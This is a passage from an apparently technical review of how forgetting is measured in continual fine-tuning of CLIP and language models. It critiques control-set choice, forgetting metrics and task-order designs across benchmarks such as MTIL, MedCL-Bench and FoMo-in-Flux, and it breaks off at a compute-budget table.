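Zhang and colleagues describe traffic signs as out of distribution for CLIP, meaning unlike most of its pretraining data. They cite CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the signs, which is well below that of a simple classifier trained on features from ResNet50, an older image network. CLIP does not fall well below that classifier on the other five datasets. They add that the class descriptions are very detailed (one is "blue circle with white forward arrow mandatory"), so the model can match pictures to words without much grasp of what a sign means. By contrast, they suggest that CIFAR100's everyday objects overlap with the general knowledge that ImageNet tests, so training on them may interfere with that knowledge.

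Distance from the pretraining data is supposed to explain one large loss, and closeness to the control set is supposed to explain the other. Both explanations could be right, but without a measure of distance, together they would fit almost any result.

The six runs rule out a simple version of the first explanation, in which ImageNet accuracy falls more when CLIP starts out weaker on the new dataset. CLIP starts at 24.45 percent on aircraft and 68.25 percent on CIFAR100, yet training on CIFAR100 lowers ImageNet accuracy more. Dataset size doesn't explain the pattern either. Birdsnap has almost as many images as CIFAR100 and nearly eight times as many as CUB-200, but training on it lowers ImageNet accuracy less than training on either of them.

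The number of classes per task is a more plausible explanation. Traffic signs have four or five classes in each task and Birdsnap has 50, and ranking the six datasets from fewest to most classes per task almost matches their ranking from most to least damage. This may be because many captions are identical in a batch of images from four classes, so the contrastive loss pushes images away from captions that describe them correctly.

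Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with each dataset split into 20 tasks instead of ten, which halved the number of classes per task without changing the domain or the images. With replay, ImageNet accuracy was lower in all six runs, falling from 42.10 to 32.58 for CIFAR100 and from 17.34 to 9.72 for traffic signs. Some of the apparent effect of domain in the first table therefore probably comes from how the evaluators split the data.

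A later paper, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), avoids several of these complications. Xia used a version of CLIP that splits images into larger patches and trained it on four datasets, with 1,480 to 1,880 images from each and all the classes together. The control sets were CIFAR-100, Food-101 (dishes) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects). The table shows the share of the original zero-shot accuracy that remained after full fine-tuning, at the learning rate with the best validation accuracy for each dataset.

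| Training dataset | Learning rate | Accuracy on it | CIFAR-100 retained | Food-101 retained | ImageNet-R retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00001 | 97.2 | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.00001 | 71.8 | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| Pet breeds | 0.00003 | 88.3 | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.00003 | 94.6 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |

Training on traffic signs again did the most damage on every control set. The model trained on all 43 classes together, so small tasks can't be the whole explanation. The detailed descriptions don't seem to be necessary for the damage either, because Xia left the text encoder frozen and trained a separate classifier on the image features.

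The learning rate accounts for some of the other differences. After training on satellite images, the model retained 55.0 percent of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest of four learning rates and 3.7 percent at the highest. At the rate Xia selected for pets and traffic signs, it retained 22.3 percent. That is almost the same as for pets, so the apparent advantage of satellite images over pets on CIFAR-100 comes from their lower learning rate. It is still three times the figure for traffic signs, so the training domain also matters, but nobody has yet isolated which property of traffic signs causes the difference.

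### A different winner for each metric

Zhang and colleagues' own method, selective parameter update (SPU), tries to learn a new task by changing very few weights. It works in three steps:

1. It considers only the first layer of the two-layer network inside each transformer block, which leaves about a third of CLIP's weights. Earlier research had described this layer as a set of pattern detectors.
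2. It computes the gradient of the new task's loss for each of these weights, averages it over a sample of images, and selects the 10 percent of weights in each layer with the largest averages (ignoring sign). A small change to a weight with a large gradient should reduce the loss more than the same change elsewhere.
3. It freezes everything else and trains the selected weights, with replay of earlier tasks.

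Only about 4.7 million of CLIP's 149.5 million weights change during a task. Choosing them takes little compute, since a single batch of 128 images gives almost the same results as a quarter of the dataset.

The next table compares SPU with some of the other methods. SLCA trains the encoders at a very low learning rate and then adjusts the final layers. LoRA-EWC combines LoRA with a penalty on changing weights that matter for general image-caption data. "Random weights" is SPU with its second step replaced by a random choice of weights.

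| Method | Accuracy gain | Average forgetting | ImageNet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −11.82 | 34.81 | 27.42 |
| Plain fine-tuning with replay | 18.48 | 13.88 | 17.56 |
| LoRA-EWC with replay | 15.14 | 2.49 | 1.45 |
| SLCA | 1.02 | 5.65 | 0.81 |
| ZSCL | 9.01 | 9.91 | 0.36 |
| SPU | 21.34 | 4.51 | 0.94 |
| SPU with random weights | 17.73 | 3.06 | 0.04 |

Among the complete methods, SPU has the largest gain, LoRA-EWC with replay forgets least, and ZSCL loses the least on ImageNet. Like the untrained copy, though to a lesser degree, SLCA loses little because it learns little, and it ends up below the original CLIP on three of the six datasets. SPU would be a better choice than SLCA for almost anyone, since it gains 20 points more on the new tasks while losing only 0.1 points more on ImageNet.

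In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues subtract the ImageNet loss from the accuracy gain. Plain fine-tuning with replay (0.92) and SLCA (0.21) score nearly the same on this measure, although fine-tuning changes the model greatly and SLCA changes it very little.

The row for random weights is the most surprising, because choosing the weights at random almost eliminates the ImageNet loss and still gives nearly twice ZSCL's gain. SPU therefore protects general ability mostly by updating few weights, whichever they are. Compared with random choice, choosing weights by their gradients adds 3.6 points of new-task accuracy but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updating random weights preserves more because their gradients are smaller, so training changes them less. This may be part of the reason, but the study used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's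 step inversely to the size of its recent gradients, which should weaken the effect.

Forgetting can also increase with almost no change in ImageNet loss, so testing only on a control set can miss it. When SPU updated 50 percent of the candidate weights instead of 10 percent, average forgetting rose from 4.51 to 7.76, while ImageNet loss rose only from 0.94 to 0.95.

SPU's accuracy gain is 12 points higher than ZSCL's, but replay may account for much of the difference, since SPU uses it and the comparison lists ZSCL without it. Adding replay to a smaller version of LoRA-EWC raised its gain from 2.59 to 14.73 points, an increase about as large as SPU's lead. Replay probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though, because SPU still gained 16.18 points with a quarter of the usual storage.

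ZSCL's first place on ImageNet is also fragile. After the aircraft run, its ImageNet accuracy was 65.53, two points above the original CLIP, and the average counts this as a negative loss. Without that run, its average loss over the other five datasets rises from 0.36 to 0.82 points. With 20 tasks per dataset, ZSCL's ImageNet loss rises to 3.31 and its accuracy gain turns into a loss of 2.32. SPU's results hardly change (a gain of 19.18 and an ImageNet loss of 0.97), so it overtakes ZSCL on ImageNet in the longer sequence.

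### Forgetting below zero

SPU's forgetting is −7.87 on traffic signs and −0.39 on CIFAR100. Forgetting is usually calculated as the best score on a task at any earlier checkpoint minus the final score, so it is negative when the model does best on the task at the end. *CLASP* (2026), a study of image generators that learn new concepts one after another, reports both this measure and a version that includes the final score when finding the best, which can't be negative. The two agree to within 0.0004 for the study's baselines, all of which peak before the end.

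Improvement on old tasks is a little surprising in a class-incremental run, since each new task adds more wrong answers to choose from. Replay seems to be responsible. On traffic signs, adding replay changed forgetting from 55.48 to −7.40 for plain fine-tuning and from 13.23 to about −7 for LoRA-EWC. With replay, the model keeps training on the first signs and learns to separate them from the later ones. When Zhang and colleagues cut SPU's storage to a quarter, forgetting on CIFAR100 rose from −0.39 to 4.87.

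Negative forgetting values make averages harder to interpret. SPU's average forgetting of 4.51 combines two negative values with 14.42 on aircraft, 12.78 on Birdsnap, 4.84 on CUB-200 and 3.26 on cars. If the negative values counted as zero, the average would be 5.88. The improvement on traffic signs lowers the published average, but a user who adapts CLIP to aircraft should expect about three times as much forgetting as that average.

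A negative forgetting score also doesn't mean that the model kept its accuracy on other data. Plain fine-tuning with replay had forgetting of −7.40 on traffic signs, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 17.34 in the same run.

### Which images count as unrelated

Zhang and colleagues use ImageNet as a sample of the pretraining distribution, to represent what CLIP already knew. This is reasonable because ImageNet covers a wide range of objects, but some of its classes overlap with the training datasets. It contains dozens of bird species, for example, so training on birds could improve accuracy on those classes while reducing it on others. Measuring accuracy for each ImageNet class would show whether this happened. It would also test the idea that training on CIFAR100 interferes with recognizing objects that the two datasets share.

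Xia's results show how much measured forgetting can depend on the control set. The model trained on satellite images kept 84 percent of its accuracy on food but only 41 percent on CIFAR-100. The control set also changes how the training datasets rank. Training on pets looks less harmful than training on textures when measured on food (39.7 percent of accuracy retained against 33.8), but more harmful when measured on ImageNet-R (29.4 against 38.4).

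The differences between control sets are even larger with LoRA. After training on traffic signs (GTSRB), Xia measured retention of 97.6 percent on food, 95.7 percent on ImageNet-R and 67.2 percent on CIFAR-100. Testing only on food would have made the method look nearly harmless. Training on satellite images (EuroSAT) gave a similar pattern (99.0, 97.2 and 86.4 percent), but training on pets or textures didn't. Image quality may be the reason, because CIFAR-100, EuroSAT and GTSRB all consist largely of small pictures that look blurry when enlarged to CLIP's input size. If so, datasets with unrelated subjects can still be similar in a way that affects forgetting.

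A broader control group, such as the 22 datasets in a later benchmark, makes it less likely that one unusual dataset will determine the result. Researchers still have to choose which datasets to include and how much weight to give each.

This question matters more when a method trains on outside images. ZSCL's default reference images come from ImageNet, so testing the model on ImageNet would favour it. Training uses no labels, but it directly holds the model's outputs steady on the same kind of image as the test. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ZSCL instead used Conceptual 12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images from the web. This avoids the direct overlap, but most of the images are general web pictures, much like CLIP's pretraining data and closer to ImageNet than to satellite images or X-rays. An ImageNet loss of 0.36 is therefore good evidence that ZSCL preserves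 performance on everyday photographs, but weaker evidence for other kinds of image. LoRA-EWC used the same collection to estimate which weights to protect.

Zheng and colleagues compared several sources of outside images on MTIL, using a simpler version of ZSCL with distillation only:

| Images for distillation | Transfer | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current task | 56.7 | 66.5 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet | 56.8 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
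| Conceptual Captions | 57.2 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR100 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 80.7 |
| Flowers | 54.7 | 66.0 | 80.8 |

Using ImageNet images instead of the current task's images barely improved zero-shot ability (56.8 against 56.7) and mainly raised the Average and Last scores. However, MTIL's datasets are mostly specialised, so they don't test how using ImageNet as a training aid affects results when ImageNet is also the control. A direct test would give each image source two control sets, one similar to it and one different. If a method did well only on the similar set, its apparent retention would depend heavily on the choice of control.

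### Weighting datasets by similarity

The usual way to combine several control sets is a plain average. *AWARe* (2026), for instance, divides the final accuracy on each earlier task by the original accuracy and averages the ratios. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget Why You Started*, object that averaging can hide serious losses. Training on one domain often improves accuracy on similar domains, and in an average these gains offset losses elsewhere, so a model that has lost some abilities can appear to have retained them.

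Their alternative, similarity-calibrated retention (SCR), gives less weight to datasets that more closely resemble the training data. In the paper's official code, RL-MIND's *DFA-MoE*, the evaluator measures CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the control datasets before the first task and after each task. A second program uses the original, frozen CLIP to compute how similar each task is to each control dataset, and a third combines the accuracies and similarities into the score. Kang and colleagues report that their evaluation exposes weaknesses in existing methods that ordinary protocols miss. They also use it to support their own method, so results from other groups would be valuable.

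As a hypothetical example of such weights, suppose that training improves accuracy on a similar dataset by 10 percent (a ratio of 1.10) and reduces it on a dissimilar one by 30 percent (a ratio of 0.70). Each dataset's weight is 1 minus its similarity to the training data, and the score is the weighted average of the two ratios. This rule was chosen for illustration because it is the simplest one with the property that Kang and colleagues want.

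| Similarity of the improved dataset | Similarity of the damaged dataset | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (plain average) | Not used | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

The model and its accuracies are the same in every row. With well-spread similarities, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.79, which makes the damage easier to see, as intended. In the third row, the frozen model ranks the datasets correctly but gives them nearly the same similarity, which halves the correction. This is a realistic concern because Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces*, found that raw similarity scores from pretrained models tend to bunch in a narrow, high band regardless of how related two items are, though their order agrees well with human judgement. Tacheny rescales the scores to match human ratings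 without changing their order.

Rescaling can't fix the last row, where the frozen model gets the order wrong and a damaged model appears to have lost nothing. CLIP's similarity estimates are likely to be least reliable on the kinds of images it handles worst, which are often the ones people want to train it on. If blur does link traffic signs to CIFAR-100, the score would also depend on how strongly CLIP's features reflect image quality rather than subject. An evaluator could check this with little compute by recomputing the similarities with a second, unrelated image model and seeing whether the ranking of methods changes.

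Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their CIFAR100 result conflicts with the assumption that similar datasets mainly benefit. They think training on CIFAR100 lowered ImageNet accuracy because the two datasets overlap. If they are right, similarity sometimes causes interference instead of improvement, and a rule that gives similar datasets less weight would understate one of the largest losses in their study. Reporting the plain average, the weighted score and the result for each dataset would show both effects.

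Xia looked for a warning sign that needs no control set. The best candidate was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the original and fine-tuned encoders arrange the same images relative to one another, with 1 meaning no change. Xia computed it on a few hundred unlabelled images from the training domain. Across 48 runs on satellite images and pets, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with CIFAR-100 retention, and a further 48 runs on textures and traffic signs gave 0.95. CKA was about as accurate after the first of six passes through the data as at the end, so someone could use it to stop a harmful run early.

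CKA is less dependable for comparing domains. Among the fully fine-tuned models in Xia's table, the one trained on pets kept 21.8 percent of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, and the one trained on traffic signs kept 7.0 percent. Yet CKA was 0.68 for pets and 0.71 for traffic signs, which wrongly suggests slightly more damage from pets.

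## The same tasks in different orders: rotated image sequences and reordered text tasks

Plain fine-tuning ended ten points lower in one of MTIL's two orders than in the other. Two orders can reveal this sensitivity, but they give little idea of how often a different order would change the ranking of methods. *Select and Distill* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a larger and more systematic set. The evaluator lists K datasets in any order, then repeatedly moves the first one to the end until there are K sequences. Three datasets would give ABC, BCA and CAB. Each dataset comes first once, so that later training on all the others can make the model forget it, and last once, so that earlier training on all the others can damage zero-shot accuracy on it.

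Their first sequence is aircraft, textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), flowers, food, pets, cars and human actions (UCF101). They left out MTIL's broader datasets, such as CIFAR100, because their class names might overlap with those of other datasets.

### The worst drop

Yu and colleagues report final average accuracy and two measures based on the lowest accuracy that a task reaches. *TASSO*, which uses the same protocol, gives the exact calculation. For a sequence of T tasks, the scores for task j are

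Forgetting = R(j,j) − [ lowest R(i,j) over rows j + 1 to T ]

Zero-shot degradation = R(0,j) − [ lowest R(i,j) over rows 1 to j − 1 ]

The published figures average forgetting over every task but the last, and zero-shot degradation over every task but the first.

In the invented table from the first section, accuracy falls from 85 to a low of 75 on task A and from 92 to 80 on task B, so forgetting is (10 + 12) / 2 = 11. This matches backward transfer because both tasks reach their lowest accuracy at the end. The next table shows the results if accuracy on A drops to 60 after task B, instead of rising to 90, and then recovers to 75.

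| Measure | Original example | With a temporary drop to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer | −11 | −11 |
| Forgetting from the best score | 13.5 | 11 |
| Average drop over later checkpoints | 7.25 | 14.75 |
| Worst drop | 11 | 18.5 |

Only the last two measures count the temporary drop as extra forgetting, and the worst-drop measure counts it in full. That measure would have shown the drop on flowers in MTIL, where one model lost about 30 points and regained most of them by the end.

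Zero-shot degradation in the original example is 60 − 55 = 5 for task B and 50 − 45 = 5 for task C, an average of 5. Averaging over checkpoints, as the Transfer score does, gives a loss of 4.25.

The two approaches can disagree more with real data. In the full accuracy table that *TASSO* gives for the first sequence, zero-shot degradation is 0.36. Averaged over checkpoints, the same scores are 0.02 points above the original CLIP's, so the model appears to have lost nothing. The 0.36 also includes some cancellation, because accuracy on textures and satellite images never fell below the original, so their drops are negative. Counting those drops as zero would raise the figure to 0.46, and the loss on cars alone was 1.20.

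When scores are noisy, the worst drop tends to overstate losses, as does forgetting measured from the best score. The overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints, and a dataset trained eighth has seven checkpoints before its own training, compared with one for a dataset trained second.

### Results from eight rotations

Yu and colleagues' own method, SnD, distils from two teachers: the original CLIP and the model from the previous task. It compares the two teachers' features for each of 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet images. The new model mainly copies the previous model when the features differ a lot, because the image then probably resembles something in the earlier tasks, and mainly copies the original CLIP when they are close. After training on aircraft, the average distance between the teachers' features was 1.06 for aircraft images and at most 0.17 for the other seven datasets.

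TASSO distils only from the previous model and measures the change in features as an angle instead of a straight-line distance. It adds a second training loss, computed in a 144-dimensional part of CLIP's 512-dimensional feature space, to help the model learn the new task. The table gives each method's mean over the eight sequences, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Zero-shot degradation |
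|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.17 (68.69–78.03) | 12.04 (8.80–19.17) | 21.15 (16.46–24.81) |
| LwF | 78.81 (76.78–80.65) | 8.56 (6.37–10.41) | 10.03 (8.25–12.02) |
| MoE-Adapters | 82.29 (79.68–83.97) | 2.71 (1.15–4.71) | 2.17 (0.63–4.31) |
| ZSCL | 82.92 (81.89–84.30) | 3.64 (2.13–4.89) | 3.00 (1.84–4.02) |
| GIFT | 83.46 (81.93–84.25) | 3.95 (3.08–5.81) | 2.89 (0.80–4.39) |
| SnD | 84.92 (84.48–85.50) | 1.20 (0.59–1.79) | 1.96 (1.21–2.79) |
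| TASSO | 85.89 (85.68–86.11) | 0.67 (0.40–0.96) | 0.47 (0.12–0.68) |

TASSO has the highest final accuracy in all eight sequences and SnD the second highest, so their ranks don't depend on the rotation. MoE-Adapters beats ZSCL in five of the eight sequences, by 0.27 to 1.30 points, but has a lower mean accuracy because it loses the other three by 2.29 to 3.24 points. It is ahead of ZSCL in the first sequence and more than three points behind in the second, so a paper that used only one sequence could rank the two methods either way.

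For plain fine-tuning, forgetting is lowest in the sequence that starts with satellite images and highest in the one that ends with them. This would make sense if training on satellite images did unusual damage. When they come first, the model has not yet learned any other dataset to forget, and when they come last, the damage affects the seven datasets learned earlier. It would also explain why the sequence that ends with them has the smallest zero-shot degradation. But the sequence that starts with them should then have the largest, and its degradation of 19.54 is below the mean.

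*TASSO* offers a similar explanation for its own results. Zero-shot degradation is 0.19 when textures come first and 0.68 when they come last, perhaps because learning about textures helps CLIP with later datasets. Random variation could explain this difference just as well. Seven runs of the first sequence that differed only in random seed gave values from 0.36 to 0.85, a range of 0.49 points, while the range across all eight sequences was 0.56. The main results use the same seed as SnD for a fair comparison, and that seed gave the lowest of the seven values. The average of the seven was 0.59.

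TASSO's final accuracy varied by 0.64 points across those seeds and by 0.43 across the sequences, so these experiments show no effect of task order beyond chance. TASSO leads SnD by 0.97 points on average and by at least 0.55 in every sequence.

### What rotation leaves out

The eight rotations are an unusual sample of the 40,320 possible orders of eight datasets, because each dataset directly follows the same one in every sequence except the one it starts. Food, for example, always comes directly after flowers unless it is first. The results therefore can't show how well a model learns or retains food after training on cars, or whether an apparent effect of position comes from the preceding dataset.

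The first and last datasets also change together. Whenever satellite images come last, flowers come first, so the high forgetting in that sequence could come from either position or both.

A balanced Latin square, a design that researchers use in medical and psychological experiments, would reduce this problem without any additional training runs. For four tasks, it could consist of these sequences:

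- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each task still occupies each position once, but it also comes directly after every other task once. With eight datasets, eight such sequences would cover all 56 ordered pairs of adjacent tasks, whereas the rotations cover eight. (An odd number of tasks usually needs twice as many sequences as tasks.) The design doesn't balance the effects of tasks two or more places earlier, and because each pair would appear only once, an evaluator couldn't measure the effect of a single pair very precisely.

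### Easy and hard text tasks

The Long Sequence benchmark has 15 English text tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) ran it in six orders. Three came from earlier work, one goes from easy tasks to hard ones, one is the exact reverse of that, and the last is mixed.

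All three methods in the next table keep the language model's weights frozen. For each task, they learn a soft prompt, which is a short series of trained vectors placed before the input. ProgPrompt keeps every prompt and joins them in sequence, while SHLPT uses the similarity between tasks to determine what to reuse. GRID merges prompts that seem redundant and allows only valid labels as answers. At test time, none of the methods is given information about which prompt belongs to the question.

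Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the hard-to-easy order causes less forgetting. The table shows backward transfer in percentage points, averaged over four models (T5-large, T5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B).

| Method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Models that forget less in hard-to-easy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | −44.1 | −34.4 | 4 of 4 |
| SHLPT | −56.4 | −51.2 | 4 of 4 |
| ProgPrompt | −66.8 | −69.0 | 0 of 4 |

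The conclusion holds for GRID and SHLPT but not for ProgPrompt. Tiwari and colleagues also tested GRID and ProgPrompt on five other models from the T5 family. ProgPrompt again forgot more in the hard-to-easy order on all five. GRID forgot less in that order on four of them, though by only 0.05 points on one, and more on T5-base. Whether hard tasks should come first therefore seems to depend on the method.

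Hard-to-easy isn't generally GRID's best order, either. On five of the six T5 models up to the "large" size, GRID forgot least in one of the orders from earlier work, which Tiwari and colleagues didn't arrange by difficulty.

The two orders also differ in more than difficulty. The easy-to-hard sequence groups tasks by type, starting with four sentiment tasks and ending with a word-meaning task and reading comprehension. Reversing it changes which type the model sees last and which skills it learns first. Testing difficulty by itself would require several orders that go from easy to hard but arrange the types differently.

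The paper's accuracy scores can't be used to answer the question, because they don't seem to come from the same test as backward transfer. With T5-large in the first order, ProgPrompt has an average accuracy of 75.7 and a backward transfer of −72.75. If 75.7 were the final average in that test, accuracy on each task just after training on it would have to average about 144 percent.

### Ten biomedical datasets in eight random orders

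In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew eight random orders of ten biomedical text datasets and used the same eight for every method. The tasks include answering medical questions, checking scientific claims and identifying drug interactions. The main experiments use T5-base, with at most 1,000 training examples per dataset.

The next table gives final average accuracy for eight of the eleven methods. Joint training on all the datasets is an upper reference. The adapter method and TCL train small task-specific modules and freeze the rest of the model. L2 penalises any change from the previous task's weights, while EWC mainly protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. GEM and replay store only five examples per task.

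| Method | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 76.08 | 75.15 | 76.97 | 1.82 |
| Adapter | 72.48 | 72.01 | 73.27 | 1.26 |
| GEM | 70.86 | 66.83 | 73.69 | 6.86 |
| TCL | 70.53 | 69.75 | 71.37 | 1.62 |
| Replay | 60.35 | 58.05 | 63.55 | 5.50 |
| L2 | 59.10 | 51.86 | 69.89 | 18.03 |
| EWC | 48.14 | 41.34 | 56.19 | 14.85 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.52 | 19.37 | 36.24 | 16.87 |

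Joint training has no task order, so its range of 1.82 points roughly shows how much results ordinarily vary between runs. The ranges for the adapter method and TCL are no larger, as expected of methods that store what they learn from each task in separate modules that later tasks can't overwrite.

The gap between the adapter method and replay is 12 points, far more than either method varies between orders, and the adapter method wins in all eight. The gap between replay and L2 is only 1.25 points, while L2 alone varies by 18. Subtracting L2's accuracy from replay's in each order gives these differences:

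| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay minus L2 | 4.74 | 0.51 | 1.54 | 7.82 | 6.25 | 1.46 | −3.32 | −9.00 |

An evaluation that used only one task order could favor either method, since replay wins clearly in the fourth order and L2 wins even more clearly in the eighth.

Zeng and colleagues test such differences with a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either. The test therefore averages the eight differences under all 256 combinations of plus and minus signs and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the real one. For replay and L2, 132 of the 256 are, so a gap this large would arise by chance about half the time. Zeng and colleagues also find no reliable difference between the two, but they find that the adapter method and TCL are better than replay.

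Their experiments with larger models use only the first task order. Some of the changes in score between models are too large to be likely effects of order. GEM, for instance, scores 68.8 with T5-base under the shorter training schedule of these experiments but 38.2 with Qwen-0.6B, a small model with a different architecture. Smaller differences between methods on the larger models are less certain, because whether replay or L2 scores higher can depend on the order.

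### Averages that hide the change

An average over tasks can barely change even when results on individual tasks change a lot. *MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) trained models for images and text on seven tasks, in one order (A) and its reverse (B). The table shows how many points LLaVA-1.5-7B lost on each task between learning it and the end of the sequence.

| Task | Place in A | Loss in A | Place in B | Loss in B |
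|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, text only | 1 | 27.58 | 7 | – |
| Arts | 2 | 17.02 | 6 | 24.37 |
| Maths with images | 3 | 20.19 | 5 | 16.42 |
| Economics | 4 | 37.36 | 4 | 17.14 |
| Medicine | 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 8.11 |
| Reading text in images | 6 | 2.63 | 2 | 6.48 |
| Science | 7 | – | 1 | 31.39 |

The paper reports average backward transfer as −15.37 for A and −16.58 for B. Applying its formula to these losses gives −17.93 and −17.32, which are even closer together. The −15.37 comes from dividing by all seven tasks instead of the six before the last. The two averages also cover different tasks, because backward transfer leaves out whichever task comes last.

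Economics is the most informative row because it is fourth of seven in both orders. Three tasks follow it each time, yet the model loses 37 points on it in one order and 17 in the other. Apart from any random variation between runs, that difference must come from which tasks come before and after it.

The arts row also shows that the number of later tasks is a poor guide to forgetting here. The model loses 17 points on arts in order A, where five tasks follow it, but 24 points in order B, where only a text-only maths task follows.

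The effect of order also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the loss on arts is 18.40 in order A and 12.95 in order B, the opposite of LLaVA's pattern. Advice about where to place a task based on one model may not apply to others.

In *CL2GEC*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether placing similar tasks next to each other reduces forgetting in Chinese grammar correction, using 10,000 sentences from academic papers in ten disciplines. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, on one discipline at a time, and compared an order that groups similar disciplines with the average over five random orders. They report unexpected interference between related disciplines. Order also affected the balance between precision (the share of the model's corrections that are right) and recall (the share of errors that it corrects). The benchmark's main score gives more weight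 to precision, so an order that leads the model to make fewer but more accurate corrections could score better even if the model hasn't retained more.

The similarity order is compared with the average of five random orders. If those five differ by several points, the similarity order could score above or below their average even if similarity has no effect. Showing all five results would let readers see whether the similarity order falls outside their range.

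### Comparing methods across orders

Every method should train on the same task orders, as in the rotations and MedCL-Bench. Evaluators can then compare two methods within each order, which removes the effect of anything that makes an order hard for both. In the rotation results, LwF is ahead of plain fine-tuning in all eight sequences, by 0.62 to 8.83 points. Comparing only their ranges makes this advantage look much less consistent, because LwF's worst accuracy (76.78) is below plain fine-tuning's best (78.03).

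The number of orders limits how strong the evidence can be. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win in all five orders about 6 percent of the time. For six orders the figure is 3 percent, and for eight it is 0.8 percent. Five orders therefore can't meet the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided sign-flip test, even if one method always wins. Comparing many pairs of methods makes the threshold stricter. With the Holm correction that Zeng and colleagues use, a win in all eight orders is guaranteed to count as significant only if there are at most six comparisons.

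Random orders also support a broader conclusion than rotations do. Eight random orders are a sample of all possible orders, so the average and spread of their results are evidence about orders that nobody ran. Rotations share nearly all their neighbouring pairs of tasks, so their results may vary less than those of random orders, or vary around a different average.

A company that can choose the task order may care about a method's best result across orders, while a hospital that has to train on data as they arrive should look at the worst. ZSCL's mean accuracy is only 0.63 points higher than that of MoE-Adapters, but its worst result is 2.21 points higher.

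To find which task switches harm performance, Zeng and colleagues track "transition shock", the change in average accuracy on all the tasks so far when the model learns a new one. This average includes the new task, so a hard task can lower it even if the model forgets nothing. Calculating the change over only the earlier tasks would avoid this problem.

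## Sixty-three datasets under a fixed compute budget: when order changes the path but not the end

In MedCL-Bench, where models could revisit few or no old examples, the order of ten tasks changed one method's final accuracy by 18 points. Continual learning research often imposes this restriction, but storing data is much cheaper than training on it. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a server with eight A100 processors at over $30 an hour and that of storing a terabyte at under $25 a month.

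FoMo-in-Flux, the benchmark from *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024), therefore limits compute but not storage. CLIP learns from 41 datasets with 1.76 million training images in total, including birds, satellite images, tissue slides and computer-drawn shapes. The other 22 datasets serve only as controls. Most of the datasets came with class labels but no captions, so Roth and colleagues generated a caption for each image, which lets training continue with CLIP's original contrastive loss.

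The new data arrive in 20 updates, each with different concepts (classes such as a bird species or a type of building). In every update, 34 percent of the training examples are new, 33 percent come from a buffer of all data from earlier updates, and 33 percent come from two million captioned web images, which represent the pretraining data.

### Two scores and a path

After each update, the evaluator computes two averages. In the notation of the accuracy table, with H(i,k) for accuracy on control dataset k after update i, they are

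Knowledge accumulation = [ R(i,1) + … + R(i,41) ] / 41

Zero-shot retention = [ H(i,1) + … + H(i,22) ] / 22

(For the three datasets that test matching images to captions, the score is how often the right match is among the top five.)

Accumulation includes datasets that the model hasn't reached yet, so it starts at CLIP's zero-shot average and not at zero. The invented table from the first section, with three tasks and one control set, gives these values:

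| | Retention | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 65 | 50 |
| After A | 60 | 62.7 |
| After B | 55 | 75.7 |
| After C | 50 | 81 |

Roth and colleagues plot each row as a point, with retention on the horizontal axis and accumulation on the vertical axis, and join the points into a path. The path matters because if a company releases the model after every update, its users work with all 20 versions, and a final score describes only the last. The path also shows temporary damage. With plain fine-tuning, retention drops sharply in the first few updates and then partly recovers.

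Neither score measures forgetting directly. In the invented example, accuracy falls by 15 points on A and 12 on B after task C, but accumulation still rises by 5.3 points because accuracy on C rises by 43. A flat path could mean that the model has stopped changing, or that it is forgetting as fast as it learns.

The 22 control datasets are a much broader check than ImageNet alone, but many closely resemble the training data. The model trains on Mapillary traffic signs, CIFAR100, and three sets of satellite and aerial images, while the controls include GTSRB (also traffic signs), CIFAR10, and EuroSAT (satellite images). CLIP starts at only about 50 percent on GTSRB, so a large gain there could mask losses on other controls. Six of the 22 controls are ImageNet or variations on it, so they make up more than a quarter of the score.

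### What each method can do with the same budget

The whole sequence has a budget of 1.8 billion GFLOPs (a GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations), or 90 million per update. Counting operations alone would ignore memory, which determines what hardware a method needs. Roth and colleagues therefore use memory-adjusted FLOPs:

cost of a step = operations × (method's peak memory / peak memory of plain fine-tuning)

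A step of plain fine-tuning takes 63,395 GFLOPs for a batch of 512 images, so each update allows 90,000,000 / 63,395 = 1,420 steps. The other methods get more or fewer:

| Method | Operations per step, relative | Peak memory, relative | Steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
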